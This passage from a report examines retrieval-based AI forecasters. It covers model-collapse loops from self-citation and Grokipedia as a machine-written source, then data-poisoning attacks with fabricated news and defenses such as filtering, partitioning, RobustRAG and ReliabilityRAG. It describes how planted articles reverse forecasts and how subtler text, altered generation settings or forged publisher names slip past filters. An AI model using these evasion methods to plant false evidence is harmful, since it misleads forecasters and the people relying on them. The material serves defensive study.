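Across all the experiments, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% ended in collapse. Their detailed results imply that about 8% had already collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles, so the loop accounts for most, but not all, of the collapses. In a control run without the model's own articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

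After one self-authored article had replaced an original page, 23% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, compared with 29% after such articles had replaced every page. Part of the reason is that the models generally named an item in more of their ten answers than there were sources mentioning it. This effect leveled off at around five of the ten sources. An item with a small lead among the sources can therefore appear in nearly all the answers.

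The answers the model settled on depended partly on chance. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different names remained each time. In a simulation about the best video games, all ten initial answers named *Half-Life*, but none of the final answers did. Agreement among the final answers was therefore not evidence that the model had found a better answer.

### Its own style or its own answer

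The models cited their own articles more often than other sources. In the first round that mixed the two kinds of source, self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. A large gap remained among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, relevance and organization, with rates of 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for the others. This comparison helps account for the possibility that self-authored articles are more useful because they answer the exact question, since GPT-5.2 scored them higher on all three measures.

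Druck and Smith found that whether a page was AI-generated had no detectable effect once they accounted for quality. About 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions were also AI-generated, yet the answers to only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. A large share of AI-generated pages therefore doesn't by itself make a model's answers identical.

Druck and Smith suspect that models favor their own work, but they could not tell whether the cause is the writing style or the answer in the text. Another kind of test offers some evidence. In an experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product, research paper or film, and strongly preferred the AI-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

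*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed these results to test whether each model also had an extra preference for its own descriptions. It compared how often a model chose its own text with the rate expected from that text's popularity with all five models and how often that model chose AI text in general. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. In Druck and Smith's simulations, self-authorship added about 26 points to the citation rate.

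The two results are consistent if content matters more than style. Laurito and colleagues' descriptions all drew on the same facts, so only the writing could differ. In *RAG Collapse*, an article the model wrote itself also contains the conclusion it would probably reach anyway. Żatuchin cites an earlier study where the generated passages restated what the model would already have said, and the extra preference for a model's own text was much larger, at about 15 points.

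This explanation is still an inference. The five models in Żatuchin's analysis date from 2024 or earlier, and one of the experiments measured choices between two texts while the other measured citations. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, though his data are public.

If the explanation is right, removing AI-written pages would not stop AI answers from influencing later ones. A journalist might ask ChatGPT which airlines are likely to fail, then write up its list in her own words. Her article would repeat the model's answer, but no detector would flag it. Druck and Smith describe the same risk. Different models that already tend to give the same answer might also reinforce one another.

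### How closely the simulation matches the web

Druck and Smith's simulations show that the loop can happen, but it would probably happen more slowly on the real web. In every round of the simulations, someone publishes an answer to exactly the same question. Two of the three designs also guarantee that the model reads it. The third uses a real search, and about three-quarters of those runs still ended in collapse, but that search covered only the original pages for one question and the articles added since.

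No new human writing appears during the simulations either. This matters a lot for forecasting, because reporters publish new facts while a question is open. New articles would compete with the old AI answers in search results, and a forecaster that prefers recent news would drop many of the old answers. The loop should therefore be weaker for a heavily covered election than for whether a small airline will survive until 2030, since months may pass without any real news about the airline.

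The type of question also limits how far the results apply to forecasts. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because those have one correct answer, so ten identical answers would be a good sign. There is no correct list of the best video games, so the simulations measured loss of variety but could not measure loss of accuracy. Forecasting questions fall between these two types because they will have a definite answer, but nobody knows it yet, and reasonable forecasts can differ.

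Both researchers work for the search-marketing company Graphite, but they have published their raw data, and the control run supports their main finding. GPT-5.2 did much of the scoring, including judging whether two answers were paraphrases. This is less of a concern for the comparison questions, where collapse depends on a list of names that anyone can check.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

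The clearest real example of AI answers becoming sources is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's Grok model writes and edits the articles, which numbered about 885,000 at launch. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia therefore had about 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia, but Law's employer, Ahrefs, estimated that it received 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. AI tools were citing Grokipedia far more than its small human audience would suggest.

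ChatGPT seems to cite Grokipedia mainly on subjects with little other coverage. In a test by The Guardian, it cited Grokipedia nine times in answer to just over a dozen questions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* says that these answers concerned obscure matters, such as who owns certain Iranian foundations, and that ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about the attack on the US Capitol. Claude's answers have also included Grokipedia content, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. In the live tests, planted pages likewise worked best where they had little competition.

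Grokipedia's articles offer less independent support than their number suggests. Law compared 10,000 of them with the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects and found the texts very similar in meaning, so a forecaster that reads both may be reading much the same material twice. Where the two differ, Grokipedia's sources tend to be worse. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia articles not published under a Creative Commons license were 3.2 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable.

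An AI-written source can also go out of date without warning, as Grokipedia did in 2026. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion in the three months before their article appeared on 5 August. They also compared saved copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June, but readers' suggestions to add this to its page were still waiting for review.

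A forecaster that relied on the SpaceX page in July would have believed the company had not yet gone public. Heavy news coverage would have corrected that error. The same gap on a small company's page might have gone unnoticed, because Grokipedia would have been one of the few sources available. Monakhova reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok had begun reviewing articles again by the end of September.

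The citation count dates from early March 2026 and may now be too high. Stan Ventures (2026), a marketing agency, reported that by April Grokipedia ranked in Google's top three results for about 7,100 search terms, down from a peak of about 25,200. The agency also suggests that ChatGPT had stopped drawing on the site earlier.

All these figures describe chatbots and AI search tools, not forecasters. They show that AI systems do use a machine-written reference work, but only Grok is using its own writing when it draws on a Grokipedia page. The closest case to the loop in *RAG Collapse* would be if xAI's own forecasting system, which searches the web, retrieved an article that an earlier Grok model had written. Allaham and Diakopoulos found a similar case, in which AI search tools cited many pages from an AI-powered research site that also appears to publish a machine's answers as reference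 material.

### What a recycled forecast could do

The simulations did not collect probabilities, so the effect on forecasts has to be worked out from these studies and some arithmetic. A forecaster could misuse its own earlier work in two ways.

The forecaster could count the same evidence twice, as the opening section described. Suppose that one airline in ten with Norvane's general profile fails within a year, or odds of 1 to 9. In March, news of Norvane's debts multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. In April nothing has changed, but the forecaster finds a page with its March forecast and multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, or 80%. In this worst case, the forecaster gives the page as much weight as new evidence of the same strength. If it gave the page half that weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, the forecast would rise to 62%.

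The forecaster could also treat the old forecast as an expert opinion and stay close to it. Suppose that in May the lenders give Norvane more time, and a fresh forecast based on the evidence would be 15%. If the system finds the March page and averages its 40% with the new 15%, it reports 27.5%. If Norvane survives, the squared error is 0.08 instead of 0.02. Here the loop makes the forecast respond too slowly to good news, whereas double counting changes the forecast even when there is no news.

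*RAG Collapse* gives some reason to expect the second mistake, because the models kept returning to conclusions they had already published. It also suggests that the usual warning signs would disappear. Forecasting systems sample several forecasts partly because a wide spread indicates uncertainty, but samples that all draw on the same earlier answer will agree closely even when the evidence is poor. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor would then find few disagreements to investigate.

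### Why more forecasts would add less

The loop could also reduce the benefit of combining forecasts from different systems. As with the ten agents in the AIA copy, that benefit shrinks as the errors become more closely related. If each of *k* errors has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, their sum has variance *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ², and dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

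σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

For ten forecasts, this is 0.19σ² when the correlation is 0.1 and 0.82σ² when it is 0.8. Averaging *k* forecasts with correlation ρ does as well as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) unrelated ones, a quantity that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. Ten forecasts are therefore equivalent to about 5.3 unrelated ones when the correlation is 0.1, but only 1.2 when it is 0.8.

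Both values are realistic. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people in a crowd, while the three models in his test averaged 0.77. Those models did not search the web, so recycled answers cannot have caused their high correlation. Because the models were already so similar, the loop could do only limited further harm to an average of their forecasts. Raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.9 would increase the variance of a ten-forecast average from 0.79σ² to 0.91σ².

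A more varied group could lose more of the benefit of averaging. If ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 began reading the same published AI forecasts and their correlation rose to 0.5, the variance of their average would almost double, from 0.28σ² to 0.55σ². These numbers are illustrative, since the size of any such rise is unknown. But some evidence suggests that shared reading makes forecasters more alike. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), agents that receive separate pieces of evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantially than agents that receive the same evidence.

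Designers already look for models whose forecasts differ from the rest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) searched for the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts among several models and found that using only one was never the best choice. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace, because its forecasts had the lowest correlation with the others. Such a model would become less useful if its searches began to return the other models' published forecasts.

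Market prices could also pass AI forecasts on to later AI forecasters. If AI agents do much of the trading in a prediction market, a forecaster that receives the current price is partly relying on other models' forecasts. Traders with better information can profit by correcting a bad price, whereas nobody earns money by correcting an old forecast on a website. But a thinly traded question may have few such traders, and a forecaster that submits something close to the market price would then mostly repeat what other AI systems had concluded.

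## Defenses that remove or isolate suspect articles

The simplest defense is to warn the model that what it reads may be false. When Chen and colleagues added security advice to the instructions of three research-agent models, the models' rates of endorsing manipulated claims fell from 31% to 25%, from 20% to 13% and from 17% to 6%. Warnings seem to help little in forecasting. The standard instructions in Zhang and Stadie's tests already included a warning that the news might be unreliable and should be weighed critically, but one fabricated article still reversed 82% of the stock forecasts it contradicted.

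Other defenses remove suspect text before the model makes its forecast, or limit the number of forecasts that any one article can influence.

### Asking a model which passages are fabricated

Passage filtering adds a step between the search and the forecast. Microsoft and NVIDIA already offer tools that screen retrieved text for problems such as hidden instructions and private data, and Zhang and Stadie applied the same idea to false news. Their system retrieves five passages. The forecasting model reads each one separately, with the current date, and answers whether it is fabricated. The system deletes the flagged passages, and the model forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases, the system deleted every passage and the model forecast from the question alone.

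The filter removed the fabricated article 99.7% of the time, and the share of forecasts that changed sides fell from 74% to 23%. The attack probably did not cause most of the remaining reversals, because 17% of such forecasts change sides between two runs without a planted article.

The filter also removed 34% of genuine passages. When the researchers gave the system a fresh genuine article that it had not found itself, the filter removed it 47% of the time. With no attack, filtering changed 27% of the decisions a user would make from the forecasts. Rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. Filtering also made the system more cautious. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% were still large enough and on the same side after filtering.

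### Why real news looks fabricated

Zhang and Stadie tested the models' judgment separately by showing them 975 passages, one at a time. One in five was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The passages described events from after the models' training, so the models could judge only whether a report sounded plausible and read like news. Real events are often surprising, so a true report can seem implausible. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) gives an example from January 2026. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that the capture had not happened, and Perplexity suggested that such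 claims came from misinformation. Two days later ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, so CJR blames the failure to search more than the age of the training data. Zhang and Stadie's filter doesn't search either, and they did not test one that does.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found the same limit when models judged reports about invented people, whom they could not already know about. The models accepted false and true claims at nearly the same rates.

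The models in the table did have some ability to recognize fabrications, since they flagged 98% of them and only 46% of genuine passages. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. An operator can't give that hint, because on most days none of the passages is fabricated. If a share *q* of the passages is fabricated, then

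share of flagged passages that are fabricated = 0.98*q* / (0.98*q* + 0.46(1 − *q*)).

When one passage in five is fabricated, 35% of the passages that the filter removes would be fabricated. That share falls to 2% when one passage in a hundred is fabricated, so 98 of every 100 removed passages would be real news.

The choice of judge makes a large difference. GLM-5.3 Flash missed 8% of the fabrications but flagged far fewer genuine passages than the others, so it may be the better choice for a system that is seldom attacked. In the filtering test, each forecasting model judged its own passages, so it is unknown how well a separate judge would work. Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged passages most readily of the four, did not take part in that test, which helps explain why the filter removed 34% of genuine passages and not 46%.

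A filter may also wrongly remove more articles on some subjects than on others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge genuine articles from a collection of mostly celebrity news. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called entertainment stories fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Telling the model to act as an entertainment fact-checker halved DeepSeek's false alarms but barely helped GPT-5.2. An operator would need to measure wrongful removals separately for each model and subject.

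The filter is much weaker against subtler false articles, which stay closer to genuine news. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, it removed 35% of these, almost the same rate as for genuine passages, so it essentially could not distinguish the two. The subtler articles reversed 32% of opposed forecasts with or without the filter. The filter still has some value, because attackers must use these less effective articles to get past it.

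### Keeping an article away from most of the forecasts

Partitioned retrieval comes from RobustRAG, a defense for systems that answer questions from retrieved text (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one group, so nobody has to recognize a false article.

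The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with one vote per passage. Suppose one of ten passages is malicious and the nine genuine ones split six to three. The attacker can add only one vote, so the leading answer still wins by six to four. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the genuine votes is larger than the number of malicious passages. With one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could prove that two older models would answer 69% and 71% of such questions correctly, whatever the malicious passage contained. The guarantee weakens as the number of malicious passages rises. In a test with short written answers, it had disappeared by the time half the passages were malicious.

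Zhang and Stadie adapted this idea to forecasting by dividing the archive itself. A fixed rule assigns each passage to one of eight parts, effectively at random. The system makes eight forecasts, searching a different part for each, and reports the median. An article in one part can normally affect only one forecast.

Suppose the eight forecasts of Norvane's bankruptcy, based on genuine news, are 22%, 25%, 26%, 28%, 30%, 31%, 33% and 36%. The median is 29%, halfway between the middle two. Now suppose a false report raises some of the forecasts to 95%, starting with the lowest, which raises the median the most.

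| Forecasts corrupted | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 30.5% | 38% |
| 2 | 32% | 47% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 65.5% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 72% |

One corrupted forecast, however extreme, cannot control the median because the two middle values still come from genuine news. The mean rises steadily with each corrupted forecast, while the median barely moves until half are corrupted and then fails abruptly.

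On stock questions, partitioning reduced the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. This comparison favors the defense because all eight forecasts read the article without partitioning, while only one read it with partitioning. When the systems ran their own searches, the reversal rate was 20% for eight forecasts that shared the whole archive and 15% for the partitioned system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasts that shared the archive did fairly well in this test because their searches often missed the article.

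Partitioning makes a planted article easier to find, because each part holds only an eighth of the competing genuine news. On a similar set of questions, a single search of a whole archive found the article in about a quarter of runs. In the partitioned system, searches for 14% of the individual forecasts returned it, slightly more than one in eight, so the search of the article's own part nearly always found it. The figure can exceed one in eight because the archive stores an article as several passages, which may fall in different parts. The defense therefore relies on taking the median of the forecasts to limit the effect of the corrupted one.

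That makes it weak against larger numbers of planted articles. With four articles about the same invented event, planted text reached an average of 36% of the forecasts, or about three of the eight, and more on some questions. The reversal rate rose to 38%, no better than the 33% without partitioning.

Partitioning also weakens the effect of true news that only one article reports. If a single trade journal reports that Norvane has missed a lease payment, its story reaches one forecast in eight and has little effect on the median. Zhang and Stadie found that the defense reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third. With no attack, the defense changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run of the system with eight forecasts.

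### One forecast per document

Lu and Zhang tested a version of RobustRAG that removes nothing from the archive and processes each retrieved document separately. It makes one forecast from each document that passes the relevance filter and one without any documents, then reports the median of these forecasts.

With a single fabricated article, this defense, which takes the median of about seven forecasts per question, reduced the average shift from 0.13 to 0.03 and the reversal rate from 56% to 18%, close to its background rate of 12% to 13%. With five articles arguing for yes, the average shift fell only from 0.215 to 0.132 and the reversal rate from 74% to 52%. Planted articles often supplied most of the forecasts, so the median was usually a corrupted forecast or close to one.

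Unusually for a defense, isolation also made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, improving the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The standard Qwen system tends to raise its forecast with each extra document, and reading documents one at a time avoids this, so the gain may not carry over to better forecasters. Even with isolation, the system was less accurate than it was with no news.

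A forecast based on one document also can't combine evidence from several. One article may describe Norvane's debts and another its falling ticket sales, and the danger may be clear only from both. Xiang and colleagues found a similar problem in question answering, where reading passages one at a time reduced one model's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Reading them in groups of three removed the loss but weakened the guarantee, since each malicious passage could then corrupt a larger share of the answers. Their method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary question answering.

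### Filters based on text statistics

Another kind of filter measures how predictable a text is, without considering what it reports. Language models tend to write in words that language models find likely. Perplexity puts a number on this. If a model gives the *i*-th of *N* words a probability *pᵢ*, based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A text has a perplexity of 3 if the model gives every word a probability of one third, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the median perplexity was 2.9 for the fabricated articles and 8.9 for genuine news.

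With its threshold set to wrongly remove 5% of genuine articles, the filter removed every fabricated article written with the default settings, or 92% when a different model measured the perplexity. After a simple change in how the attacker's model generated the text, the filter caught only 31%. The articles that got through reversed 67% of opposed forecasts, not much below the 74% with no filter.

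Newer models may produce text that passes such a filter unedited. Zhang and Stadie scored their fabricated articles with a version of Binoculars, the detector that performed poorly on real web pages in the large study of AI-generated web content. Of the 230 articles drafted for prediction-market questions, 226 scored within the normal range for genuine news, though the researchers had not selected articles for their ability to pass the detector. This version relied on two small, old models, so a stronger detector might catch more.

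Some filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups passages by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated. Its weakness is the opposite of a median's, because it has little to detect when only a few documents are planted. It can also remove genuine documents that agree closely, such as a dozen newspapers' versions of one accurate agency report about Norvane.

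*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks, the last of which uses a language model to test the passages for consistency. Against an attacker who had adapted to the defense, this check reduced successful attacks from 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each query. Both methods were designed for factual questions, so they might do worse on recent news.

### Filtering inside every part of the archive

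Zhang and Stadie combined passage filtering with partitioning because filtering catches invented stories, however many there are, and partitioning limits the influence of any single article, even a subtle one. The system makes eight forecasts, each from a separate part of the archive, and reports the median. For each forecast, it retrieves five passages and uses only those that pass the filter. The table shows the share of opposed forecasts that the attack reversed. Even without an attack, about 9% reverse on a re-run.

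| Planted articles | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented story | 15% | 11% |
| 4 articles about one invented story | 38% | 11% |
| 4 subtler articles | 17% | 7% |
| 8 subtler articles | 18% | 14% |
| 16 subtler articles | 26% | 18% |

The combination stopped both kinds of attack when there were four articles, but it became less effective as the number of subtler articles grew. With sixteen subtler articles, planted text survived the filter in 38% of the individual forecasts. On 38% of the questions, it survived in most of the eight forecasts.

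Before running the larger tests, the researchers decided to count the defense as beaten if reversal rose at least 10 percentage points above its level with four articles and the increase was unlikely to be chance. With sixteen articles, reversal rose by 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20), which met that threshold. The defense failed only partially, however, because the test had 42 questions and the 18% reversal rate is not clearly different from the 9% background rate. A separate measure showed a clearer effect. The attack changed 17% of decisions, compared with 9% in a plain re-run.

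The combined defense has drawbacks even when no one is attacking. With no planted articles, it changed 29% of decisions, and its filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it checked. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls in addition to the searches (40 to judge passages and eight to forecast), compared with eight for the same system without defenses.

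Changed decisions are not necessarily worse, and Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy when they tested the two defenses separately. But their test was unlikely to detect a loss, because it used only stock questions, and on the main set the undefended single-forecast systems predicted the direction of the price correctly just 48% of the time. Discarding news does little visible harm to forecasts that are no better than a coin toss. It could do much more harm on political or economic questions, where a single real report may nearly settle the answer.

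### Why the open web cannot be partitioned

To partition an archive, an operator needs to assign every document to a part and restrict each search to one part. This is easy with a private news database. But a system that searches the open web sends its queries to a search company and gets back a ranked list of pages. It has no copy of the index and can't limit a search to one part of it, so a planted page that ranks highly can appear in every agent's results. The AIA Forecaster could partition the internal news collection it uses, but not the rest of the web.

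Zhang and Stadie conclude that the passage filter is the only defense they tested that web-searching systems can use. Such a system could still separate the pages after the search, as Lu and Zhang did with documents, and Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG with web search in mind. However, separating results does not stop planted pages from filling the list. Each part of a divided archive supplies its own genuine articles, but if six of ten search results are planted, most of the forecasts made from them separately will be corrupted.

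*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that needs only the search results. The model answers the question from each page separately, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, favoring higher-ranked pages when two sets are the same size. The paper's proof that this excludes malicious pages assumes that at most a fifth of the results are malicious. It is unclear how well the method would work for forecasts, because genuine articles often support different probabilities. For example, an accurate report on Norvane's debts might suggest 50%, and an accurate report on its new routes might suggest 15%.

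An operator could also assign different websites to different agents, so that no single site reaches all of them. Zhang and Stadie list this among the controls they did not test.

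## Defenses that weigh sources by origin and independence

Several researchers want AI forecasters to check who published a report and whether anyone else has confirmed it, as journalists do. Passage filters and medians do neither, since filters select text by how it reads and medians limit how many forecasts a text can change. Among defenses based on origin or independence, an allow-list of publishers seems to be the only one with published tests on a probability forecaster. Researchers have tested the others on question answering, or have only proposed them.

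### How much a report should count

Suppose there is a 15% chance that the fictional airline Norvane will go bankrupt this year. A given newspaper reports a missed lease payment with probability 0.5 if the bankruptcy is coming and 0.1 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such a report on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(report if bankruptcy is coming) / P(report if not).

The old odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176. One report multiplies them by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives 0.882, or a probability of 47%.

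| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 5 | 47% |
| Five independent reports | 5⁵ = 3,125 | 99.8% |
| One report and four copies of it | 5 | 47% |
| One report, with a 20% chance that someone plants it whatever the truth | 0.60/0.28 = 2.1 | 27% |
| Five reports, with a 20% chance that one party plants all five | 0.225/0.200 = 1.1 | 17% |

Copies of a report add no evidence because they would appear whether or not the original was right. Even a single report is weaker evidence if it might have been planted. If the chance of planting is 0.2, a report of a coming bankruptcy appears with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 if the bankruptcy is coming and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it is not.

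In the last row, five reports are weaker evidence than one because an attacker could easily publish all five. Even if the bankruptcy is coming, five newspapers would all discover the missed payment independently only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The forecast is 17% when one party could have written all five reports, though the exact figure depends on these assumptions. If each report instead had its own separate 20% chance of being planted, five of them would raise the forecast to 89%.

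### Publisher labels and allow-lists

Lu and Zhang tested whether their standard forecaster takes the publisher into account by labeling the same fabricated articles with different sources. The average shift was 0.215 for a major news agency, 0.212 for an obscure website and 0.214 for an outlet that appears often in the archive. These differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

The label may never have reached the forecasting model, which may explain this result. The model reads summaries of articles, and the instructions for writing them require details from each article but not its publisher.

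Other experiments show that models do respond to a source's name when they see it. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given contradictory claims clearly preferred the more reputable source. Repeating the less reputable source's claim could reverse this preference, and changing the instructions did not fully prevent that. Extra training combined with instructions about credibility made the models much less sensitive to repetition.

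Showing the forecaster the publisher's name could therefore help, but only if the name is genuine. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested a model that reads both images and text and found that a news organization's logo was enough to change the model's assessment of an item's credibility. When the design of a respected newspaper conflicted with a written label, the model followed the design in all six cases.

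The software around a model can make it more susceptible to invented credentials. When Chen and colleagues ran three models inside the agent program OpenClaw, Gemini 3 Flash became 31.8 percentage points more likely to endorse a brand backed by a source with invented credentials, while the other two became 9 to 11 points less likely.

An allow-list is a filter outside the model that restricts which publishers it can use. Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 publishers with the most articles, out of about 10,600. Five fabricated articles from obscure publishers then had no measurable effect, with an average shift of −0.004 and a reversal rate of 14%, close to the background rate. But when the same articles carried the names of publishers on the list, the shift returned to 0.213 and the reversal rate to 77%.

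This test assumes that an attacker can get a false publisher name into the archive. That could be easy if the archive copies the name from the page or from a third-party feed. It is much harder if the crawler records the web address the page came from. A list based on those addresses should stop most false labels, including look-alike addresses, although Lu and Zhang did not test one.

### What a verified origin can prove

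A secure web connection shows that a page came from a server authorized to use a domain name, such as a newspaper's, but not who runs the site or whether the page is true. The check happens only when someone fetches the page, so an operator who buys articles from a news service has to trust the service's record of where they came from.

In a signed feed, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from each article, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, even if the article has passed through several other companies. The forecaster still needs a reliable list of which key belongs to which publisher.

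Content credentials apply the same idea to individual files. They are signed records of who made a file, when, and how it was edited, so they can show, for example, that a photograph came from a particular news agency. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. So far it has been used mainly for images, video and audio. Anyone can remove the credentials, so a file without them is not necessarily suspicious. A signer can also state a false date unless an independent service confirms the time.

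None of these methods can show that a report is true. The false Walmart announcement came from GlobeNewswire, the false offer for Avon was on the regulator's filing system, and the altered map of Myrnohrad was on the website of the Institute for the Study of War. All three would have passed a check of the domain or the distributor's signature. Checking signatures would have helped more with the Tether article, which carried a Reuters label but would have lacked a valid Reuters signature.

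*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) gives another reason to verify sources. In its experiments, coordinated documents filled all ten search results, and no content check on documents entering the archive could stop them without rejecting too many genuine ones. Admitting documents only from vetted sources avoids this limit but requires a way to prove identity, which open archives usually lack.

### How ReliabilityRAG selects pages

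ReliabilityRAG, the defense by Shen and colleagues, doesn't need to know who wrote a page. It combines agreement between pages with a measure of their reliability, usually their search rank. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers the question from each retrieved page separately.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If this is above 0.5, the system marks the two pages as incompatible.
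3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no incompatible pair. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model answers the question again, using only the pages in that set.

Suppose the last two of five pages are malicious, and the comparison misses the contradictions between page 5 and pages 1 and 2. The largest sets with no detected contradictions are then {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, and the system chooses the first because page 3 ranks above page 5. With up to 20 pages, a computer can check every possible set, about a million at most, in milliseconds.

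If the comparisons were perfect, all genuine pages agreed, and fewer than half of the pages were malicious, the method would keep exactly the genuine pages. They would form a consistent set containing more than half of the pages. Any consistent set with a malicious page would leave out every genuine page, so it would be smaller.

Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for imperfect comparisons. At most a fifth of the *k* pages may be malicious, which leaves *m* genuine ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the comparison wrongly finds a contradiction between two genuine pages, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a genuine and a malicious page. The guarantee requires

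ε₁ < μ/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*em*),

where *e* is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a small positive constant. The chance that the chosen set contains a malicious page then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

With 20 pages, four of them malicious, and μ = ¼, the conditions allow ε₁ up to 1.6% and ε₂ up to about 25%. There will then usually be a consistent set of at least 12 genuine pages. To join a set of that size, a malicious page would have to escape detection in 11 comparisons. If the comparison misses 20% of contradictions, the chance that any set of 12 with one malicious page appears consistent is at most about 0.04%.

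That calculation treats the 11 misses as independent, as the proof does. In practice, a carefully worded false page might go undetected in all 11 comparisons for the same reason. But the method can also work outside the limits of the proof. In simulations with an ε₁ of 5% and an ε₂ of 20% or 40%, malicious pages rarely got through until there were about three among 10 pages or seven among 20.

For longer lists of results, a second version of the method draws 20 random pairs of pages, answers the question from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. If malicious pages have a tenth of the total sampling weight, a pair is free of them with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The chance that fewer than half of the 20 pairs are free of them is then at most about 2%.

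### ReliabilityRAG's results, and why forecasts are harder

The table shows the share of 100 current-affairs questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from ten pages, with and without one page containing a false statement.

| Defense | No attack | False page ranked first | False page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

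ReliabilityRAG prevented most of the damage and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. It led RobustRAG by 3 points when the false page ranked first, but the test had only 100 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. With small models, it added less than half a second per question.

The version that samples pairs is weak when the malicious page ranks first. In tests with 50 pages and a page containing hidden instructions, the malicious page was in the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked last.

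This matters for forecasting because planted articles often rank highly. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the best-placed fabricated article had an average rank of 3.4. A search by meaning ranks articles by how closely they match the question, whoever wrote them. Shen and colleagues started with Google's results, but they re-sorted them with a relevance model and chose the malicious page's position themselves, so even in their tests the rank measured relevance more than reliability.

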